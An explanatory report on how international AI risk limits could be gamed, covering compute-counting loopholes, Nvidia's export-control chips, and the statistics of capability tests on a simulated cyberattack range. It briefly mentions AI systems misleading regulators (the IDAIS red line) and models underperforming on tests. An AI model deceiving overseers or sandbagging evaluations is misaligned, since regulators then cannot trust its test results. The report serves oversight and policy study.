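# How international AI risk limits can be gamed: staying just below a red line or shading a risk estimate

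## Two ways to write a limit and what counts as gaming each

An international limit on AI risk is a rule that states agree on about how dangerous an AI system may be, or about which systems people may build and how they may use them. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They aim to prevent large-scale harms such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that nobody can switch off.

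States can write such a limit in two ways. A *red line* forbids a named act, capability or kind of system, however small anyone estimates the danger to be. An example is "No AI system may copy itself without human approval." A *risk ceiling* sets a numeric cap on the probability, or the expected amount, of a specified harm over a specified period. (The expected amount is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over the outcomes.) An example is "The chance that this system causes a thousand deaths in any one year must stay below one in a million." Most writers call a risk ceiling a "risk threshold", and Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, note that "red line" has no universally accepted definition.

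### How each form reaches a verdict

A red line produces a yes-or-no verdict by defining what is banned and then testing for it. For the ban on self-copying, somebody has to define copying and approval, and a tester then checks whether the system copies itself without approval. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, stresses that the definition has to be exact enough for a tester to work with. It suggests setting one boundary for clearly acceptable conduct and another for clearly unacceptable conduct, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. This may work for self-replication, but it is much harder for "power-seeking". The essay also distinguishes lines on use, which restrict what people do with AI (no mass surveillance), from lines on behaviour, which restrict how the system is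 designed (it must refuse to help anyone with a biological weapon).

Often nobody can observe the danger itself in advance, so the rule-writer sets a *proxy threshold*, a limit on something measurable that stands in for the danger. A common proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and gives their providers extra duties. Crossing that threshold triggers duties rather than a ban, but the test is still a yes-or-no comparison of a count with a limit. Another proxy is a *capability threshold*, a level of tested ability at which a developer has to add safeguards.

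A risk ceiling takes more steps to check. Analysts list the scenarios in which the system could lead to the harm, estimate the parameters of each (how many people would try, how often they would succeed, how much the system would help), combine these into one risk estimate and compare it with the ceiling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which much of the later work on AI risk thresholds builds on, took the model from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A company whose estimate exceeds the ceiling adds safety measures and estimates again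 until the result no longer exceeds it.

A risk estimate can depend heavily on its inputs, as some invented figures show. Suppose the cap is 1 in 10,000 a year and the analysts consider a single scenario. They put the yearly chance that a capable group attempts an attack at 1 in 100, and the chance that the model's help makes the attempt succeed at 1 in 100. The product is 1 in 10,000, exactly at the cap. If another analyst puts either input at 1 in 200, the same system passes with an estimated risk of half the cap.

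The cap also means little until somebody specifies which harms it covers, over what period, in what territory and through what chain of causes. Koessler and colleagues point out that a twelve-month window would fit the business year but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also cite US launch regulators, who once set a separate cap of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) and later replaced them with one cap of 100 in a million for all three together. The total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but an operator with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed under the old rule and passes under the new one.

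A limit with a number in it can take either form. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is a measured line, so two engineers with the same training logs and counting rules should get nearly the same count. "One in ten thousand a year" is a cap on an estimate. Analysts assessing the same AI model can reach very different estimates in good faith, because there is little data from past incidents and most of the inputs come from modelling and expert judgement.

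### Limits that people have proposed

Most proposals are red lines. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, published five of them in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, seeking undue power, giving substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The fifth line forbids a system to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the others, so it is in effect a rule against gaming by the AI itself. The statement also puts the burden of proof on developers. Terms such as "undue", "substantial" and "serious" still need to be defined.

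The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, went to governments in September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. It asks them to agree on international red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. By mid-2026, more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations supported it. The campaign endorses no particular line, but its examples include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Some demands in 2026 were broader. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a category.

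Treaty drafts tend to limit a measurable stand-in for risk. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most set the limit in training compute, at values from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One proposal comes close to a risk ceiling. It would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and would bar everyone from developing models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. It falls short of a risk ceiling because it defines the tolerable level qualitatively rather than with a number.

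Because AI risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Developers have since done roughly this, but they have mostly skipped defining a risk threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk and seldom express risk as likelihood and severity, though newer research offers quantitative risk tiers and scenario models for setting the capability levels. A weakness of the combined approach is that if someone shades the initial risk estimate downward, the capability thresholds will be too high, even if every later test against them is honest.

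At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They may define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or deployment context. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the twelve policies that companies published afterwards. None of the policies defines a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Three give at least a rough size for the harm. xAI's figure is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer Magic also defines severe harm partly in numbers. None of the three companies says how likely such harm may be before it stops, so there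 is no ceiling to compare a risk estimate with. Numbers are also rare in capability thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Most of the others use phrases like "meaningful uplift". At least as these policies stood in 2025, a company therefore had far more room to game a definition than a published risk number.

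### Whether any limit binds states

No binding international limit of either form appears to exist as of early December 2026. The nearest treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it is essentially technology-neutral and doesn't ban any specific frontier capability or cap the probability of harm. The EU's AI Act contains enforceable red lines on uses such as social scoring, but it is the law of one bloc. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but that is a political understanding between leaders.

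Events in the autumn of 2026 support the same conclusion. On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, was still asking the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination and pressed for practical solutions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September provides for internal controls and external audits, but Mahmood (2026) notes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that it does not legally bind its signatories. On 17 November, Martin and Kelly (2026) were still arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the US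 and China.

Nobody can therefore have gamed an international AI risk limit yet. The evidence on how such gaming would work comes from the proposals, national and EU rules, company policies, and older regimes in arms control, banking and spaceflight.

### What experts expect

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on 98 statements about thresholds in the autumn of 2024. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts or from AI research. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

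| Type of threshold | Definition in the survey | Mean agreement that it should exist | A further result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing resources that went into training | 0.28 | Should not be the only test of unacceptable risk: 1.20 |
| Capability | Model capabilities and adequate mitigations | 1.13 | Weak model evaluations make it hard to set and check: 1.21 |
| Red line | Capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations | 1.01 | Companies should pause if they cross it: 1.27 |
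| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | Crossing it should mean an automatic "no": 0.00 |

In principle, the experts liked risk thresholds about as much as red lines. They thought a company should stop at a red line, but on average they were neutral on whether breaching a risk threshold should block deployment, mainly because they did not trust the risk estimates.

They also expected gaming of both kinds. The statement that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold scored 1.44. The statement that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") scored 1.20, and people raised the same worry about compute in particular in a parallel public consultation. The two statements were not a matched pair, and these opinions predate most of the current rules, so the gap in scores does not establish that estimates are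 easier to game than measurements. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). The private-sector respondents may know better how poor a proxy compute is, or they may want to avoid a measure that outsiders can check.

### What counts as gaming

*Gaming* a limit means meeting its wording or its number while defeating its purpose. Conduct that isn't gaming can look much the same from outside. A rule might forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP because its drafters want to prevent AI from gaining a certain dangerous ability.

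- A company that trains with three times that amount and files a false count has violated the rule.
- A company whose accounting software misses a computing cluster, so that it reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25, has made an honest error.
- A company that drops the big run and builds a model without the ability has complied, and the risk really is lower.
- A company that keeps an accurate count below the line and obtains the same ability by means that the count leaves out has gamed the rule.

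Under a risk ceiling, the corresponding move is *estimate gaming*, which means choosing scenarios, data, experts or parameters because they give a lower figure. A company might run five defensible versions of its risk model and submit the lowest result. Koessler and colleagues note that setting the ceiling in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also gives it a stronger reason to find less risk. They suggest that regulators themselves check the estimates, require outside assessors, or have different people estimate separate steps of a scenario.

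Staying just below a limit does not by itself prove gaming. That depends on the limit's purpose, which drafters do not always write down. If the drafters of the compute rule had only wanted to stop the largest runs from growing, a company that stays at 9.9 × 10^24 would be doing what they hoped for. But the same run defeats the rule if it gives the company an ability that the rule was meant to prevent.

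With risk estimates, intent is the harder issue. Schuett and colleagues report the concern that companies may understate risk "whether intentionally or unintentionally", and a single low number looks the same in both cases. An analyst whose sincere estimate turns out too low has made an error, but a company that sounds out three analysts and hires the most optimistic one has gamed the ceiling, even though everyone who worked on the number believed what they wrote.

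## Staying below a compute or chip threshold

Rule-writers chose training compute largely because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, whereas most other signs of danger appear only in a finished model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for compute thresholds when the US and EU rules that use them were still new. Their argument relies on "scaling laws", the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its training compute rises. Abilities tend to grow as the errors fall, and risks tend to grow with abilities. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check compute without seeing the model. And because more compute costs more, a high threshold spares small firms.

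Heim and Koessler thought compute fairly hard to circumvent as a measure, because a developer who uses less of it will usually get a weaker and so less risky model. That holds for a fixed design and training method, but developers keep changing both. They also wanted compute used only as a first filter, to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely. A treaty that bans all training above a compute threshold relies more on compute than they proposed.

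They calculate that one Nvidia A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore take about a thousand of these chips running at full speed for a year.

### What current rules count

A company whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Companies therefore have a financial reason to keep their models below the threshold.

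The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. They do not bind companies, but they do set out how the Commission will enforce the law. In general, a company counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining (the long first run on a huge body of data), the fine-tuning that follows, and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model wrote). If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It also adds the compute used to produce an older model's weights if it starts from them.

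A company may leave out the compute it uses for publicly accessible synthetic data, safety tests, exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, and training reward models, which grade a model's answers while it learns. It may also leave out the compute used to train any "parent" model in distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure to define a frontier model and counts compute from the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

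Thresholds vary much more in treaty drafts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four specify compute thresholds, and their bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest, the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and require licensing or monitoring from 10^22.

Under the existing rules, regulators depend on the developer's own compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism in the EU, the US or the UK for checking that it is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every relevant run.

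### Where the count can shrink

**Fine-tuning.** Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and at most about 14%, in the large cases they knew of. That advice is now outdated. An essay by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind policy staff compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason at length. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Together with longer thinking during use, it raised the score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%. The EU and California now count a developer's own fine-tuning, but they give each operation the same weight as one in pretraining, so the total understates how much a well-chosen final stage can improve a model.

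**Teacher models.** With distillation, most of the compute can go into training the teacher model, while the student model has its own, small compute count. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that reusing models could reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. At that rate, a model that would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch could appear in the records at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

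**Synthetic data.** Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, by Epoch AI's figures, though phi-4 relied unusually heavily on such data. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is kept private, but a company that publishes the data set may leave that compute out, even though the model has learned the same things.

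Developers often train several versions of a model and release the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving the discarded versions out of the compute total. The EU guidelines clearly count discarded samples, but they leave unclear whether discarded versions of the model count too. A company could describe a discarded version as research that taught its engineers something, or as part of a selection that made the released model better.

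Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unconnected company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the 10^25 threshold, but the first company is below that threshold and the second is below one third, so as the guidelines are written neither has to notify anyone. If the second company works on the first one's behalf, its compute is added to the first one's total, so much depends on what counts as "on behalf of".

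**Computation at the time of use.** A model can also make up for less training by working longer on each question, for example by producing many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on this *inference* compute. In its example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when the model can sample and reason repeatedly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100.

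Every answer needs the extra inference, which limits this route for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of one). Spending a thousand times that on each of a million answers would take 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU's training threshold. A state or a group with a limited number of hard problems could therefore take this route with relatively little compute, and these are the users of most concern for a rule against catastrophic misuse.

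Developers have good commercial reasons to use several of these techniques. They distil models mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. A low compute count that results from distillation is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and a developer that also wanted to stay below the threshold would leave much the same records as one that never thought about it.

### One model under several rules

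Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The usual approximation for pretraining compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer spends another 2 × 10^24 on post-training and 3 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data. It also distils the model from a larger one of its own, which took 4 × 10^25 to train. The project's total is 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

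| Counting rule | What goes in | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Pretraining | 6 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, synthetic data kept private | Pretraining, post-training, synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, synthetic data published | Pretraining, post-training | 8 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | Pretraining, post-training (no mention of the other items) | 8 × 10^24 | Below 10^26 |
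| Scher and colleagues' draft | Pretraining and post-training, each with its own limit | 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 | Above both bans |
| Whole project | All four items | 5.1 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |

The totals differ by a factor of eight and a half because they count different things, though each is accurate. The choice of total makes no difference in California, where even the whole project falls short of 10^26 operations, or under Scher and colleagues' draft, where pretraining alone is six times the limit. Accounting choices matter for models near a threshold, so developers planning such models have the most reason to argue about definitions.

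The EU also allows for error in the estimate. A provider may use any method if, in its "best judgement", the result is accurate within 30% of the *reported* figure. If the true total is 1.2 × 10^25, the lowest report within the margin is about 0.92 × 10^25 (1.2 ÷ 1.3). A true total as high as 1.3 × 10^25 can therefore have an acceptable estimate at or below the 10^25 line.

The tolerance exists for honest uncertainty, so a provider that knows its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is not allowed to report 0.92 × 10^25. But even a compute estimate can depend on assumptions, which leaves some room for gaming. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually achieved. The European Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 hours of A100 time. If the chips are assumed to have run at 50% of peak speed,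 the total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the separate threshold of 10^23 for counting as a general-purpose model. At 45%, it would be 0.97 × 10^23, just below the threshold.

A provider that estimates its training compute at below 10^25 FLOP does not notify the Commission, and so does not tell it how it calculated that figure. Regulators can still ask for technical documentation, which covers computational resources, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Developers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from keeping that documentation unless their model poses systemic risk, which initially depends on the same compute estimate.

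### DeepSeek-V3 and seven accounting principles

The best-known real example of a narrow count involves cost more than compute. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost less than $6 million. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, called the figure misleadingly low because V3 had been improved through distillation from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose development cost was left out. They argued that if a law accepted such a count, companies would move as much work as possible into the activities it exempted.

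The case shows how far a headline number can be from the cost of a project, but not that DeepSeek gamed a rule. DeepSeek disclosed in its own report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it was not answering a regulator. It later put the cost of the reinforcement learning that produced R1 at about $294,000, on top of a base model that R1 shares with V3. If the version of R1 that taught V3 cost about as much, the larger omissions were the research and the failed experiments. V3's compute count was also low for legitimate reasons. With 37 billion parameters active for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU line, and much of the saving in compute came from an efficient design.

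Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for a count that is harder to game:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spends on the project, including teachers, data preparation and discarded versions.
2. Leave out open resources that others made and the developer obtained for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.
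4. Accept reasonable estimates where nobody can get exact figures.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which triggers the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting standards regularly.

They also treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which solves much of the splitting problem but misses companies that cooperate without a contract. On its own, the second principle would open a new gap, because a developer could release a half-finished model openly and then use it without it being counted. They therefore suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. The third principle can also be gamed, because much safety training also makes a model more useful. A company therefore has a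 reason to label ordinary training as safety work, and an auditor would have to judge each claim.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest record of a company staying just under a compute-related limit comes from US export controls, which restrict chips rather than models. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep China from training powerful AI for military use. The rule covered only chips with both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence, as did the newer and much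 faster H100.

In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same performance score but with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in March 2023. Slower links hamper large training runs, which spread the work over thousands of chips, but good engineering can recover much of the loss. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

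| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Treatment under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau rewrote the rule. It dropped the link-speed condition, so the rule now covered any chip with a score of at least 4,800, including the A800 and H800. It also added a measure of performance density (the score divided by the chip's area) to stop sellers from avoiding the limit by offering many small chips in place of a large one. A lower tier of control began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

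Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its arithmetic speed was about 15% of the H100's, but it had the same link speed and faster memory. Generating text with a trained model depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was very good for running models even though it was poor for training them. Developers were meanwhile shifting more of their computing from training models to running them.

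Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable AI, she would control it the very next day. The government did not tell Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence until April 2025, when it also began requiring one for any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. But in July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant H20 licences, and in December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, whose score is more than six times the H20's, with the US taking 25% of the revenue.

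The A800 and H800 fit the definition of gaming well, because they met the wording of the rule but kept most of the ability it was meant to withhold. Nvidia correctly said in its defence that the A800 met the government's own clear test, and sellers can see from a published number what they may sell. The H20 is a mixed case because its loss of training speed was real.

The chips' specifications were known and anyone could compare them with the rule, so the delay came from rewriting the rule rather than from detection. Rewriting it took a year for the A800 and, for the H20, about eighteen months after the second rule. Chinese companies bought the chips legally in the meantime. A treaty body that needs many governments to agree on each change could easily be slower.

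### Replies and what they cost

*Wider counting* includes the compute used for teacher models and discarded runs, but it can cover far too many models. If a teacher took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and every student inherits that total, even a tiny model for a phone would count as posing "systemic risk" under a 10^25 threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 avoided this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead adjust the count for the compute that distillation or model reuse saves. That is closer to the purpose of the rule, but the saving is an estimate, so the regulator loses some of the appeal of using compute as a measure. They also want to take inference compute into account, but nobody knows that figure when a model is released, and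 much of it depends on customers.

Developers can also split one training run across many clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a training limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit stay harmless. If developers learn to train dangerous models across many small, individually permitted clusters, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to monitor far more computers, and more intrusively. Lowering compute thresholds would also add to the work of oversight, because more models would be covered. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that even the EU's current threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025.

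*Two independent metrics*, such as compute and cost, make it harder to avoid a rule by substituting one resource for another. Casper and colleagues point out that human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, so a developer who swaps one for the other lowers one total and raises the other. Two metrics prevent this kind of avoidance only if exceeding either one triggers the rule. California's vetoed SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a developer could have avoided it by staying under just one of them, much as cutting only the link speed was enough to exempt the A800. However, a rule that either metric can trigger covers more harmless projects. Cost is also an awkward metric for an international agreement, because electricity prices, subsidies and the prices that companies charge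 their own subsidiaries differ between countries.

*A power to designate models below the line* lets regulators cover improvements that no compute or chip count captures, including those from longer thinking at the time of use. In the EU, the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk if it judges that the model matches the leading ones in ability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The extra duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision, whereas a model that crosses the threshold is subject to them immediately. A developer who stays below the threshold therefore gains time even if the Commission later designates the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

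The Commission also does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so as the best models improve, a dangerous ability that once qualified a model for designation may no longer be enough. Officials also need evidence of what a model can do before they can designate it, and that evidence is usually test scores, which have weaknesses. In a treaty, the body with this power would be ruling on a member state's model from disputed evidence, and a government that agreed to the limit because it was a plain number might refuse to accept the ruling.

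## Keeping a measured capability under the line

Testing what a model can do avoids many of the problems of counting compute. In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These models, some of which advanced the frontier, fall below the compute thresholds in California and New York, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A leading model can therefore fall below a compute line without anyone trying to keep it there, which gives regulators another reason to prefer tests.

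A capability limit needs a task, a score that counts as crossing the line, and rules for running the test. The rules can determine whether the score crosses the line, even though they look like a technical detail.

### Thirty-two steps and ten runs

Companies' own capability thresholds differ widely and often depend on private tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum triggers. Its lowest trigger for hacking uses The Last Ones, a cyber range (a practice network for simulated attacks) built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An AI agent has to complete all 32 steps of the attack. A model needs extra safeguards if its rate of full completions is "distinguishable from zero" with a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed harness (the software that connects the model to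 its tools) and a number of runs that the tester registers in advance.

The trigger imposes duties rather than a ban, but a red line could use the same test. Anterola and colleagues chose "any success at all" over a cut-off such as 5% because someone would have to justify the specific number. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completions marked a visible change. The trigger also does not depend on the paper's separate model of expected harm.

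The last column below gives the lowest and highest true success rates that fit each result, with each bound at 95% confidence.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–26% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–26% |
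| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 4–51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 30–85% |

The ranges are wide because there were only ten runs. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed 3 of ten runs rather than 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If a model completes the attack in a fraction *p* of independent runs, the chance of no success in ten runs is (1 − *p*)^10. For a true rate of 5%, that is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a model that would take over this network once in every twenty attempts passes more often than not. Ten failures have a 5% chance when *p* is about 26%, so a result of 0 of 10 rules out only rates above that. Anterola and colleagues list the success probability as below 5% for the three models that never completed the attack, but so few runs cannot establish that. Ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 runs without a success, and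 ruling out 1% takes 299.

| True success rate | Chance of passing 10 runs | Chance of passing 20 runs | Chance of passing 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | almost 0 |

The paper tries to keep the verdict from depending on one lucky run by calculating a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the lowest true success rate that reasonably fits the results. The trigger fires when that bound is above zero. But a single success puts the bound above zero, however many runs there are. One success in ten gives a lower bound of about 0.5%, and one in a thousand still gives about 0.005%. The rule is therefore the same as requiring at least one success.

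Triggering the rule after one success is still reasonable. A model is very unlikely to get through 32 steps of an attack by accident, so one genuine completion shows that it has the ability. But no success in ten runs can be mistaken for proof that the ability is missing. The number of runs also determines how strict the rule is. With ten runs, a model with a true success rate of about 7% has an even chance of passing; with 59 runs, that rate falls to about 1%. A party that wanted a lenient rule could therefore ask for fewer runs on grounds of cost, without mentioning the threshold.

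Registering the number of runs in advance matters for a similar reason. A model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of no successes in a batch of ten runs, which counts as a pass. If its developer could run three batches and report only the best, the chance of a pass would rise to 72%. This resembles estimate gaming under a risk ceiling, since the developer selects among genuine results.

### Conditions that change the score

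On this range, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. A model that scores 0 of 10 at 100 million tokens might complete the attack with more, so if a rule doesn't specify a budget, a developer can pass by testing with a small one. Even the fixed budget protects only against attackers who use no more tokens than the tester.

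The harness and the choice of tasks also affect the score. On all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, the best success rate the paper cites is about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks, using its own harness. Some of the gap is real progress, because GPT-5.5 is a newer model, but nobody can tell how much from these two figures.

Whether a model crosses the line also depends on what the rule counts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, so a rule based on average steps would treat them alike, even though Mythos Preview was well ahead in full completions. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but it would already have crossed a line set at half the steps.

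A tester also has to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A public chatbot that refuses to carry out attacks may score zero even though the underlying model could do the task. That score indicates what ordinary users could do with the model, but not what someone could do after stealing it or getting around the refusals. More generally, a model may underperform on a test, so a low score does not prove that it lacks the ability.

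The timing of tests is easier to overlook. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If a limit required tests only at release, they would miss the stronger model, which Anthropic was already using internally.

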